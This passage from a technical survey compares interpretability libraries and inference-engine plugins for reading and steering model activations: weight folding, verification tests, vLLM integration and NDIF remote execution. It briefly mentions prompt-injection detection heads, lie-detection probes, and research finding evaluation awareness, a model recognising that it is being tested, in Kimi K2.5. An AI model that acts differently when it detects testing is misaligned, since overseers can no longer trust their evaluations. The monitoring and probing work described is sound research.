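The first concerns the residual stream, the running total formed as each layer adds its output to the vector it received. In GPT-2, everything that reads from the stream first applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of the stream changes nothing downstream. TransformerLens adjusts the weights that write to the stream so that every contribution has a mean of zero.

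The weights that read from the stream can be simplified in a matching way. The entries of z add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every entry in a row of W′ doesn't change the result. In the example, W′ = (6, −0.5) has a mean of 2.75, and subtracting it gives (3.25, −3.25). Multiplying either version by z gives 6.5.

TransformerLens next adjusts the final matrix, which produces the logits, so that the logits have a mean of zero. This leaves the probabilities unchanged because it shifts every logit by the same amount. A component that raises every logit equally then no longer looks important.

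Last, TransformerLens moves any fixed bias that the model adds to attention values out of the individual heads and into the bias of the layer as a whole, so that a head's output contains only what depends on the input. This works because each head averages the values from different positions with weights that add up to 1, so the average contains exactly that bias wherever the head attends.

#### Same predictions, different internals

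All these changes leave the model's probabilities the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. The raw logits at each position can all shift from the original model's by the same constant, which doesn't affect the differences between them.

Folding does change the activations. In the two-number example, a hook after LayerNorm reads (4, 3.5) in the original model and (1, −1) in the folded one. Both are correct, but a classifier trained on one model's activations could fail on the other's.

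Whether the changes affect an experiment depends on the intervention. The John and Mary patch gives the same logit difference with either form of the weights, because it copies a whole residual-stream vector between two runs of the same model, and the processed vector differs from the original only in its mean, which has no effect on later layers. Setting an attention head's output to zero also removes the head's constant bias in the original model, but not in the processed model, where the bias has moved to the layer. Two researchers could therefore run this experiment on the same head and get different effects without either making a mistake, so they should report which form of the weights they used.

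TransformerBridge leaves the weights as Hugging Face supplies them, which the TransformerLens documentation describes as the biggest change in behaviour for people moving to version 3. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. If a user replaces only the loading line in an old notebook, it will probably run normally but with different internal values.

#### Why centring needs care under RMSNorm

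Many newer models, including Llama, use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, without subtracting the mean first. The mean therefore affects the result, and a library can't remove the mean.

For x = (3, 1), LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 2 and gives (1, −1). It gives the same result if a library has already subtracted the mean. RMSNorm instead divides x by √5 and gives about (1.34, 0.45). If a library subtracted the mean first, RMSNorm would return (1, −1), and every later layer would receive the wrong input.

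The scale g can still go into the next layer's weights, because that step doesn't depend on the mean. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should turn off both bias folding and weight centring for models with RMSNorm. Centring the logits is still safe where the model turns them directly into probabilities, because its safety doesn't depend on normalisation. A developer who adds a new model family therefore has to check each step against that family's design.

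### Checking a library against the original model

The basic test is to give the library and the original model the same input and compare the outputs. If the library has centred the logits, the test should compare log-probabilities instead of raw logits.

Developers also need to compare activations part by part, because a library can produce the correct outputs and still attach a hook to the wrong place. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark` module compares the outputs of the bridge's components with those of their Hugging Face counterparts. By default, it allows an absolute difference of 0.0001 plus a relative difference of 0.0001.

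#### How close is close enough

The right tolerance depends on numerical precision. Models often run in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Near 10, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding alone can cause an error of about 0.03. TransformerLens's default tolerance allows only 0.0011 for a value of that size. In float32, which uses 32 bits, neighbouring numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, so the same tolerance is reasonable.

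Measuring how much error bfloat16 itself causes is better than loosening the tolerance, which can let real bugs through. Amazon Web Services recommends this to engineers who move models onto its AI chips. They run the original model in both float32 and bfloat16, record the difference, and divide the new version's error by it.

A ratio near 1 means the new version adds no error beyond the loss of precision. AWS accepts ratios below 1.2, treats 3 to 10 as a likely bug, and treats a ratio far above 10 as a sign that the new version lacks part of the algorithm or uses a wrong formula. For example, if the original's difference is 0.02, an error of 0.022 is fine, but an error of 0.1 needs investigation.

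#### TransformerLens's verification suite

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes a suite that tests the bridge in phases:

1. Compare the bridge with the raw Hugging Face model.
2. Compare it with HookedTransformer, with neither model's weights processed.
3. Repeat that comparison with both models' weights processed.
4. Have the model generate text and use GPT-2 to score how readable it is.

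The second and third phases convert the numbers to float32 before comparing them. Optional phases apply the weight-processing steps one at a time and in combination, which helps a developer find the step that introduced an error. Another phase covers models that accept images.

The comparison with Hugging Face shows whether the bridge is faithful to the original model. The comparisons with HookedTransformer show whether people can still reproduce results they got with the old system. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer, so the project could keep this check by first saving HookedTransformer's outputs on a fixed set of prompts. The readability score is the weakest of the four checks because it can catch a model that produces gibberish but not one with small errors in its activations.

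For at least one model family, Apertus, the test that compares the bridge with the Hugging Face model makes the latter use eager attention, as the bridge does, so that both run the same implementation. This tests the adapter fairly, but a researcher who compares the bridge with a model running a faster kind of attention may still see small differences.

#### Testing each family

Model families differ in how they normalise vectors, represent word order and arrange attention. A library working with GPT-2 is therefore little evidence that it will work with Llama, and each adapter needs its own tests. TransformerLens runs a test suite on each new adapter contributors submit and publishes the results in a compatibility table.

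The suite assumes that the model is a transformer, so it doesn't cover Mamba models, which carry a running state through the text instead of using attention. TransformerLens has 81 separate tests for these models, whose outputs match Hugging Face's bit for bit, according to the project.

The library supports about 9,000 models, but that doesn't mean someone has tested each one. The bridge's `check_model_support` function reports support and testing separately, and a researcher should look at both before starting a project.

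nnterp needs different tests, because it has no second implementation to compare. It runs Hugging Face's model directly, so the main risk is that a common name points to the wrong part. When it loads a model, it checks not only the shapes of the outputs but also that:

- attention weights add up to 1
- interventions change the output
- skipping layers doesn't break the order of cause and effect.

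Users can run the packaged tests on their own models with `python -m nnterp run_tests`. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness. For example, a hook that returned the right attention weights but with the heads in the wrong order would still pass the test that the weights add up to 1.

Comparing several independent tools can catch errors that each project's own tests miss. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, a library from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Its developers checked more than 50 models against Hugging Face and other interpretability tools, and found several cases where the other tools gave wrong outputs. They published the scripts so that others can repeat the comparison.

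Researchers can add two quick checks to any patching experiment. Copying an activation onto itself should change nothing. Copying the last layer's output at the final token from the John prompt into the Mary prompt should reproduce the John prompt's prediction exactly, because the model computes its next-token prediction from that vector alone. If either check fails, the problem is in the code.

### Local speed before the redesign

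Speed is little reason to prefer one design over another for work on a single machine. The table shows timings that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. It lists how many seconds each library took to load two of the models and to patch a batch of 32 sentences like the John and Mary example.

| Library | GPT-2 XL: load | GPT-2 XL: patch | Llama 3.1 8B: load | Llama 3.1 8B: patch |
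|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 0.073 | 4.5 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 0.074 | 5.7 | 0.348 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 0.073 | 6.0 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 0.205 | 20.6 | 0.332 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say TransformerLens loaded models slowly because it converted their weights into its standard format. The delay mattered little to someone who loaded a model once and worked with it all afternoon, but it added up for anyone whose scripts reloaded the model for every experiment. Llama took about 15 seconds longer to load, enough time to patch about 45 batches.

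TransformerLens was also slower at patching GPT-2 XL, but not the larger models. This may be because its many HookPoints add a small fixed delay at each layer. The delay would be more noticeable in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with relatively little computation in each, than in Llama, which has 32 much larger layers.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe HookedTransformer, while TransformerBridge skips the weight processing by default. nnsight has since replaced the execution method that the researchers timed.

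### What speaks for each design

HookedTransformer is still good for studying small, older models closely. Researchers can start a run at any layer, and the processed weights make it convenient to trace how one component feeds another. It is also the safest choice for reproducing published results obtained with it. But its developers plan to remove it, so it is a poor choice for new work.

TransformerBridge suits researchers who know which parts of a model they want to examine and want to examine them in many model families. Its standard names make code easy to share, and its adapters give maintainers a definite place to put tests. However, users depend on someone having written a good adapter for their model.

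nnsight is better for new or unusual architectures, and for experiments that calculate something from several activations while the model is still running. The same code can also run on a remote service. Its users have to learn the rules about order, and they need to notice when a model's own code changes, unless they add nnterp.

A team starting a library today would need an unusual reason to rebuild every model from scratch, since the TransformerLens team had the most experience with that approach and gave it up. The other two designs both run the original model, and the choice between them depends mostly on the users. Adapters are more useful to people who work with the same few places in many models, while nnsight's flexibility is more useful to people who keep inventing new kinds of intervention. In either case, the tests for each model family deserve as much of the team's time as the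 interface.

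## Reading and changing internals inside fast inference engines

TransformerBridge and nnsight normally run Hugging Face's model code, which is easy to inspect but slow at generating text. Companies that serve models to many people use inference engines, software built to run trained models fast for many requests. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), which introduces an interpretability plugin for vLLM, estimates that Hugging Face's code is about ten times slower.

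The difference matters for research that needs a lot of generated text. A team might want thousands of answers to test a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. It might also want to run a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, over an agent's long transcripts. A common workaround was to generate text with vLLM and then switch to Hugging Face's code to work with the activations.

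### Why ordinary hooks break

#### Mixed batches

An engine assembles a new batch before every run of the model. For some requests in the batch, it is still processing the prompt, while for others it is generating one token at a time. The engine flattens all the requests into one table with a row for each token (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026, *ORIGAMI*).

Suppose the 14-token John prompt arrives while GPT-2 Small is generating answers for two other users. The output of layer 5 is a table of 16 rows and 768 columns. The index `[:, -5]`, which selected one token in the earlier patching code, now selects one column, so the patch would overwrite one number in every token's vector, including the vectors of the other users' tokens. At the next step, the John request contributes one row instead of 14, so the rows shift as well.

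A plugin therefore has to work out which rows belong to which request. vLLM-Lens reads the boundaries from vLLM's records (here 0, 14, 15 and 16) and applies each operation only to the rows of the request that specified it.

#### Stored keys and values

An engine stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so each generation step processes only the newest token. At each step, a hook therefore receives one vector per request instead of vectors for the whole text.

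Engines can also reuse this store when two requests begin with the same text. The model then doesn't recompute the shared part, so a hook gets no activations for it. If the first request was steered, the stored values can carry the steering into the second. Blum and colleagues' system, OrigaMI, can't yet run different interpretability programs on requests that share stored text.

#### Models split across GPUs

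Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs then combine their results. Every GPU then has the same residual stream, so vLLM-Lens saves it from just one. But it has to apply steering on every GPU, or the copies would no longer match. Values inside a layer are harder to collect, because different GPUs hold different attention heads.

#### Recorded GPU operations

A GPU runs each step of a model as hundreds of small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one by one. *GraCE* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes these launches as a growing bottleneck as GPUs get faster. A CUDA graph avoids most of the launch overhead by recording the sequence of kernels once and replaying it with a single command. The recording fixes the size and memory address of every value, so an engine makes separate recordings for several batch sizes and pads smaller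 batches to fit.

A Python hook runs during the recording but not during the replays. If the hook launches a GPU operation, such as adding a vector, the recording includes it. But an `if` statement or a line that appends an activation to a Python list runs only once, so the code can fail without an error message.

The simplest fix is eager mode, in which the CPU launches each kernel individually. According to vLLM's documentation, the `--enforce-eager` option turns off both CUDA graphs and vLLM's model compiler. Ordinary hooks then work, but the engine loses much of its speed.

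### Putting the operation into the recording

A plugin can keep CUDA graphs by adding its operations before the engine records the graphs. IBM's vLLM Hook does this by default in its first full version. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang et al., 2026) describes three built-in operations: saving the output activations of chosen layers, saving attention queries and keys, and steering.

A vLLM Hook user lists the layers, heads and tokens of interest in a configuration file. One example file lists 41 attention heads in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B for detecting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. vLLM Hook sets aside a fixed area of GPU memory for each layer it captures. At every step, the replayed graph copies the new values there, and code outside the graph collects them for each request. Steering settings can also differ between requests.

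Researchers who need more than the built-in operations can attach an ordinary PyTorch hook, but only in eager mode. Ko and colleagues say the built-in operations add little overhead but give no figure, and they advise users to capture as few values as possible. According to documentation for IBM's *vLLM Hook* from before version 1, saving only the last token's activation keeps the delay low regardless of prompt length.

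#### OrigaMI: interpretability programs as part of the engine

OrigaMI covers more operations. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods and found that they could describe each by four properties:

- whether it reads activations, changes them, or changes them only under a condition
- what the condition is
- which part of a layer it uses
- which layers it uses.

A developer specifies these in a small language based on Python, and a compiler inserts the program into vLLM's model code before the engine records its graphs. One of their examples makes a model refuse certain requests:

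1. After layer 12, a kernel measures how similar each token's activation is to a stored vector that represents the condition.
2. It writes a yes or no for each token to a fixed place in GPU memory.
3. At layers 15 to 23, a second kernel reads that result and adds a "refusal" vector only where the answer was yes.

Both kernels run every time, so the recorded sequence never changes. The decision is stored as data instead of in a Python `if` statement. OrigaMI selects requests similarly, using a table with one bit for each request-program pair.

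With OrigaMI, an operator can also switch a program off for everyone by disabling its kernels in the recorded graph, which takes microseconds. Otherwise, the operator would have to restart vLLM, which took 28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B and about 60 seconds with larger models. The operator still has to restart vLLM to add a program that wasn't compiled in beforehand.

Memory can matter as much as computing time. A sparse autoencoder is an extra trained network that describes an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Running five of them on Llama 3.1 70B took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. That left less room for the KV cache, so the engine could handle about 35 requests at once, compared with 50 when OrigaMI switched the autoencoders off and reclaimed their memory.

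OrigaMI comes with 15 kernels and eight points where they can be attached. Adding a new kind of calculation requires writing a GPU kernel that never waits for the CPU, which is harder than writing a PyTorch hook. Someone also has to place the attachment points by hand for each new model architecture.

### Attention scores that the engine never stores

Engines use fast attention kernels, which don't build the full table of attention scores. vLLM Hook therefore saves the queries and keys and recalculates the scores afterwards for the chosen heads. This takes little compute if the researcher needs only the last token's attention in a few heads, but much more if they need every token's attention in every head.

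OrigaMI instead replaces the attention kernel with one called FlashInspect, which returns every score above a threshold τ that the user chooses. The difficulty is that a score is a share of a total, and the kernel doesn't know the total until it has processed the last key. If key c has a raw score s_c, its share after the first n keys is

e^(s_c) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

Each new key adds a positive number to the denominator, so an earlier key's share can only fall. The kernel can therefore discard any key whose share is already below the threshold.

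For example, suppose three keys have exponentiated scores of 6, 3 and 11, and the threshold is 0.25. After the first two, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33, so the kernel keeps both. The third raises the total to 20, and the shares become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55. A final pass drops the second key because its share is now below the threshold.

Each token's attention scores in a head add up to 1, so at most 1/τ of them can exceed the threshold τ. With a threshold of 0.05, that is at most 20 scores per token in each head. For a text of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect therefore returns at most 320,000 scores per head, while the full table would have 256 million.

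Blum and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens. It reduced throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recalculating the scores. But researchers who also want the many small scores, or want to change the attention pattern, still need a slower implementation.

### Capturing a whole generation in one pass

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) covers one analysis, the logit lens, for models split across several GPUs. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an activation from a middle layer, to show which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

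Their system runs on DeepSpeed, another library for running large models, instead of vLLM. A wrapper around each chosen layer saves the newest token's vector from the attention layer, the multilayer perceptron and the whole block as the model generates text. The system converts these vectors into predictions only after generation ends.

This delay saves a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, one vector per layer for 1,500 tokens takes up

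1,500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 2 gigabytes,

or about 6 gigabytes for all three kinds of activation. Saving a logit for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead would take about 31 gigabytes for each kind.

Desai and colleagues tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on four RTX A6000 GPUs. They report 20 to 25 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, up to 41 times as fast as an older logit-lens tool that they adapted to the same GPUs. The older tool reran the model for every layer, so most of the gain probably comes from avoiding those repeats. The researchers don't compare their system with the same model running without capture, so the result doesn't show how much capture slows the model.

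The figures also need checking. One table of speeds still has a note to replace dummy values with measured results, and another lists steering results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The memory calculation doesn't depend on these measurements.

The system can also steer a model by adding a vector to the attention output. But it saves activations for only one text at a time, and only for tokens that the model generates, so it couldn't reproduce the John and Mary experiment, which needs an activation from the prompt.

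### Running arbitrary code on vLLM

nnsight's vLLM backend lets researchers keep writing ordinary Python. This example, adapted from NDIF's documentation for version 0.6.2, saves the logits at five generation steps:

```python
from nnsight.modeling.vllm import VLLM

engine = VLLM("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True, tensor_parallel_size=1)

with engine.trace(john_prompt, max_tokens=5, temperature=0.0) as run:
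    saved = list().save()
    for step in run.iter[:5]:
        saved.append(engine.logits.output)
```

Only the loading line and the generation settings differ from nnsight's usual way of tracing a model, and the user doesn't have to write a GPU kernel for a new kind of calculation.

Early versions of tools for reading internals inside fast inference engines were slow. vLLM-Lens's developers compared speeds by generating 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, on one GPU and saving one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times as fast as nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM and 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's code. On this task, nnsight on vLLM was therefore slower than Hugging Face's code, which didn't use a fast engine.

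Much of that delay came from faults that NDIF could fix. The same developers provisionally tested an unreleased version of nnsight and found no difference in speed from vLLM-Lens on one GPU, although nnsight took 1.9 times as long on four. They disclosed that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the main benchmark. NDIF has released several versions of nnsight since, and 0.8.4 still includes the vLLM backend, so the 10.6-fold gap is weak evidence of how the current version performs.

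vLLM-Lens itself gives up generality, because it reads and changes only the residual stream. In return, it can spread a model over many machines, and it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. In April 2026, its developers couldn't get nnsight's vLLM backend to work across several machines without running out of memory.

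### What flexibility costs

The available measurements use different tasks and baselines, so they don't give a single ranking.

| Tool and task | Model and hardware | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrigaMI, nine programs tested separately | Four models of 8 to 123 billion parameters, A100s | 1.84% less throughput on average | vLLM 0.11.1 |
| OrigaMI, sparse autoencoders on five layers | Four models, A100s | Up to 29.9% less throughput | vLLM 0.11.1 |
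| OrigaMI, steering one layer | Llama 3.1 8B, two A100s | 1.2% longer between tokens | vLLM without steering |
| nnsight, steering one layer | Llama 3.1 8B, two A100s | 154% longer between tokens | vLLM without steering |
| vLLM-Lens, saving one layer | OPT-30B, one GPU | About 20% slower | vLLM without capture |

Blum and colleagues attribute the gap between nnsight and OrigaMI to the loss of CUDA graphs, but vLLM-Lens also uses PyTorch hooks and lost only about 20%. One likely reason is that OPT-30B is larger, so its kernels run longer and the time spent launching them matters less. The 154% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much hooks slow other models and workloads. The sparse autoencoder results also show that a heavy calculation can add substantial overhead even inside the graph.

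Some engines offer a compromise. EasySteer, a steering tool built on vLLM, runs simple steering inside the full graph, where it is about as fast as OrigaMI. For more complex changes, it splits the recording into segments and runs Python between them. Blum and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 39% in this mode. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes "breakable" graphs, which can also pause to run ordinary code. An interpretability library could pause at the few layers a researcher wants to change and keep the rest of the model recorded.

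#### Which tasks need which tool

A fixed set of fast operations suits researchers who already know which activations they want to read or change. They may want to save one layer's activations over millions of tokens to train a probe, test a steering vector on many answers, or monitor a model while people use it. It also suits audits of the largest models. Research cited by the vLLM-Lens developers found evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognises it is being tested) in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

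Arbitrary code is better for finding which parts of a model to examine. The patching sweep for John and Mary generates no text, so an engine's faster generation helps little. Gradients measure how a small change in an activation would affect the output, and methods that use them need a backward pass through the model. Inference engines usually don't support backward passes, but nnsight does on ordinary PyTorch models.

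A small set of operations can still support many methods. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 methods and classed 12 as needing only the output of the multilayer perceptron and another four as needing attention scores. However, they chose methods that people might run on a deployed model, so the survey provides little evidence about exploratory research.

Researchers can use both kinds of tool in turn. Ko and colleagues recommend finding the important layers and heads outside vLLM, listing them in a configuration file and then running the finished method in vLLM. Before trusting the results, a researcher should compare a few activations with those from Hugging Face's code and check that steering one request doesn't change the answer to an unsteered request in the same batch.

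It makes sense for a team building a new tool to support arbitrary code first, then add fast versions of the operations people use most. If the team started with the fast versions, it would have to guess which operations those will be.

### Depending on the engine's internals

All the vLLM tools rely on parts of the engine that its developers change often. vLLM's release notes list 459 code changes from 230 contributors for version 0.22.0 and 411 from 212 for version 0.26.0. Version 0.26.0 also changed how the KV cache arranges keys and values, so a plugin that reads them directly from the cache might need rewriting.

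vLLM Hook has already been through one such change. Its first version replaced part of vLLM's GPU code with its own, while version 1 attaches through an extension point that vLLM provides. It still requires vLLM's second-generation model runner, the component that prepares and runs each batch. In April 2026, nnsight's backend worked with only one version of vLLM.

The engine's own tests give plugins limited protection. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (vLLM, 2026) explains that a change can work on one kind of GPU but fail to compile on another, or slightly alter a model's outputs. A plugin also needs its own tests for the activations it captures, run on each type of GPU its users have.

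Developers can pin their tool to one engine version, but users then can't run models that need a newer version until the developers update the tool. A better solution is to get code that provides the necessary access merged into the engine. In May 2026, vLLM's Speculators project added built-in extraction of hidden states for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Interpretability researchers need the same values. Maintainers have a reason to keep a feature running if they need it for their own work.

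## Building a remote service that many researchers share

A remote-access service has to run one copy of a model fast, as an inference engine does, and also let many people experiment on that copy, even when two of them want to change the same layer in different ways. NDIF is the main public example. Its developers designed nnsight with remote use in mind, and in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, they describe remote execution as part of the library's core.

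### One request, from laptop to result

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the John and Mary experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, using a laptop that could not hold even one of the model's layers. With nnsight, the code looks like this:

```python
CONFIG.set_default_api_key("YOUR_NDIF_KEY")
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B")
layer = model.model.layers[60]

with model.trace([john_prompt, mary_prompt], remote=True):
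    layer.output[1, -5] = layer.output[0, -5]
    logits = model.output.logits[1, -1]
    score = (logits[mary_id] - logits[john_id]).save()
```

The two prompts go through the model as one batch, with the John prompt in row 0 and the Mary prompt in row 1. The first line of the block copies one activation from the John row to the Mary row. The other two lines compute the logit difference, where `mary_id` and `john_id` are the token IDs of the two names.

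The request then passes through these stages:

1. nnsight downloads the model's configuration from Hugging Face and builds an empty version of the model. Every layer has its name and shape, but there are no parameters, so it fits on a laptop.
2. nnsight packages the code in the block with the values it uses, such as the prompts and token numbers, and sends the package to NDIF's web server with the user's key.
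3. The server gives the job a number and puts it in a queue.
4. NDIF passes the job to the GPUs that hold the requested model.
5. The model runs, and the researcher's code runs at layer 60 and again at the output.
6. NDIF puts `score` in a file store. nnsight downloads it and assigns it to the variable on the laptop.

*Split submit_request from handle_response; add async submit + get_response* (Fiotto-Kaufman, 2026) describes a mode in which nnsight submits a job, keeps its number and checks later whether it has finished, so the researcher doesn't have to wait.

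The fifth stage is the hardest to build, because a model of this size is spread over many GPUs, each with a slice of every layer. In the 2024 system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a head process received the experiment and passed it to the processes that managed the other slices. None started until all had the complete experiment. When the researcher's code needed a value that was divided among GPUs, NDIF recorded how it was divided, gathered the pieces into a full table, ran the code on the table and divided the result the same way. The researcher could therefore write `layer.output[0, -5]` without knowing how many GPUs there were. nnsight's vLLM backend also gathers the pieces, runs the code and divides the result.

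### The intervention graph

At the time of the ICLR 2025 paper, nnsight recorded a graph called an intervention graph and sent it to NDIF in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. nnsight no longer uses the graph, but it is still the clearest account of what an intervention is, and the paper's case for safe sharing depends on it.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues start from the model's computation graph, C = (V, A, E), where V is a set of values, such as the output of layer 60, A is a set of operations, such as layer 61, and E is a set of arrows. Each arrow runs from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces.

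The researcher's edit is a second, smaller graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

- A getter runs from a value in the model to an operation in the edit, so the set of getters is G ⊆ V × A′.
- A setter runs from a value in the edit to an operation in the model, so the set of setters is S ⊆ V′ × A.

In the patching experiment, a getter passes the output of layer 60 to an operation that selects the John prompt's vector. The next operation writes that vector into the Mary row, which produces an edited table. A setter then passes the edited table to layer 61, which uses it in place of the original. Computing the logit difference requires only a getter, because it reads the model's output without changing anything.

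The combined graph must contain no cycle. The paper requires that, for every getter from v to a′ and every setter from v′ to a, no path leads from a back to v or from v′ back to a′. In other words, an edit can't change anything that the value it reads depends on. The patch obeys this rule because layer 61 doesn't influence layer 60.

An edit that read layer 61's output and wrote to layer 59's input would break the rule. Layer 61's output depends on layer 59, so it wouldn't exist yet when the edit needed it. To run this experiment, a researcher has to run the model twice, saving layer 61's output in the first run and inserting it at layer 59 in the second. The current version of nnsight has no such graph to check, but its `OutOfOrderError` catches the same mistake.

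Because an experiment's graph recorded in advance which values each operation needed, the server could delete a value as soon as no remaining operation would use it. Calling `.save()` on a value added an operation whose only effect was to prevent that deletion. Researchers could also store a graph under version control and run it again later.

The drawback was that ordinary `if` statements on activations didn't work, and loops that ran on the server needed special nnsight commands.

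### Why NDIF returns only what the user saves

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each produces a vector of 16,384 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, one token's layer outputs take up

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 megabytes.

A batch of 32 prompts with 100 tokens each has 3,200 tokens, so saving everything would produce 13.2 gigabytes. At 60 megabytes a second, roughly the network speed in one of the paper's tests, the download would take about 220 seconds. The patching score, by contrast, is a single number of a few bytes.

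Moving the data is an even bigger burden if the experiment runs on the researcher's machine, as it did with Petals. In this earlier system, volunteers' computers each host some of a model's layers and pass activations from one computer to the next. Researchers could intervene by receiving the activations at one layer, changing them locally and sending them back. For the batch above, one layer's output is about 105 megabytes, which takes 1.75 seconds to transfer in each direction. If a researcher patched each of the 126 layers in turn, the transfers would take more than seven minutes.

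nnsight can also create a probe on the server, train it on activations as the model produces them, and return only the finished probe. At two bytes per number, a probe that gives a single score from one layer of this model is about 33 kilobytes, while that layer's activations for a million training tokens would be about 33 gigabytes.

Returning only summaries suits researchers who know what they want to measure. Those still exploring may prefer to download a set of activations once and try many analyses on it, rather than send a new request for each idea. A service should therefore allow large downloads but not require them.

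### What the remote benchmarks measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running nnsight on a local machine with sending the same experiment to NDIF. They used OPT, a family of Meta models that comes in many sizes, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The task was the same 32-sentence patching batch as in their comparison of libraries, and the local machine had four H100 GPUs. These are the times in seconds for seven of the eight sizes:

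| OPT model | Local: load | Local: patch | NDIF: set up | NDIF: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

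Larger models took longer to load locally. NDIF had already loaded the models, so its setup time stayed below half a second. Communication added 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to each patching run. This overhead didn't rise steadily with model size, so the paper calls it roughly constant.

The paper reports that remote execution saves time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. The saving comes entirely from not having to load the model, because patching alone was slower on NDIF at every size. Loading and patching together were already faster on NDIF at 1.3 billion parameters, taking 1.04 seconds instead of 1.31. At 66 billion, they took 3.2 seconds instead of 25.6.

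The remote service's advantage shrinks as the session goes on. With the 66-billion-parameter model, the local machine was 0.85 seconds faster on each batch, so it would make up for its slow start after about 27 batches. For Llama 3.1 70B, which the paper timed separately, the break-even point is about 114 batches. A researcher with four idle H100s and an afternoon of experiments to run would finish sooner by working locally. But few researchers have such a machine, and for the rest, speed matters much less than being able to run the experiment at all.

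The figures also assume that NDIF has the model in memory and that nobody else is using it.

#### The comparison with Petals

The paper's comparison of NDIF and Petals used private copies of both on a server with one RTX A6000 GPU, connected to the user's machine by the 60-megabyte network. The two were about equally fast at simply running the model. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had NDIF send back the model's final activations, as Petals does, although it could have returned just the predicted token.

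NDIF was much faster than Petals at activation patching because it patched the activations and computed the score on the server, while Petals had to send activations to the user's machine and back. NDIF's advantage should hold on other hardware, though a faster network would narrow the gap. The comparison used a single server, so it doesn't show how Petals performs when its layers are spread over many volunteers' computers and activations also have to travel between them.

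### Queues and loading on demand

Ordinary supercomputer centres give a researcher whole machines for hours at a time. An interpretability experiment may need a large model for less than a second. If users each reserved GPUs separately, they would spend most of their reserved time loading the same parameters. NDIF instead keeps a model in memory and gives users short turns on it.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested a system that ran requests for the same model one after another. They simulated up to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. Each request had a prompt of no more than 24 words and saved one layer chosen at random. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable.

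We would expect this from a queue. If 100 requests arrive together and each occupies the model for a tenth of a second, the last user waits ten seconds and the median user about five. If one request trains a probe, which might take 20 minutes, it delays everyone behind it by that long. The test used only tiny jobs of similar size, so it gives little idea of the delays on a busy day.

Researchers can use nnsight to reduce their waiting time in two ways. They can put several prompts in one batch and apply a different edit to each, so a sweep of 60 patches can be a single run with 60 copies of the Mary prompt. They can also group several runs into a session, which goes to the server as one request. Sixty separate requests, each with half a second of overhead, would add 30 seconds even if the queue were empty.

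nnsight's `scan()` command helps too. It makes a trial run on the user's own machine with tensors that have a shape but no contents, and this catches many errors before the job joins the queue.

Long sessions are convenient for the person who sends them but make other users wait. An operator can set a time limit, load a second copy of a popular model or run long jobs at night. An operator can also put several users' prompts in the same batch. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to do this by recording which rows of the batch belonged to which user, much as the vLLM plugins do. GPUs process a few short prompts together in little more time than one, so the gain could be large. But if one user's code ran out of memory, it could end the run for everyone in the batch.

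A service can't keep every model loaded, so NDIF lets users deploy models on demand, including checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). In the current server version, the first request for a model loads it, and later requests can use it immediately.

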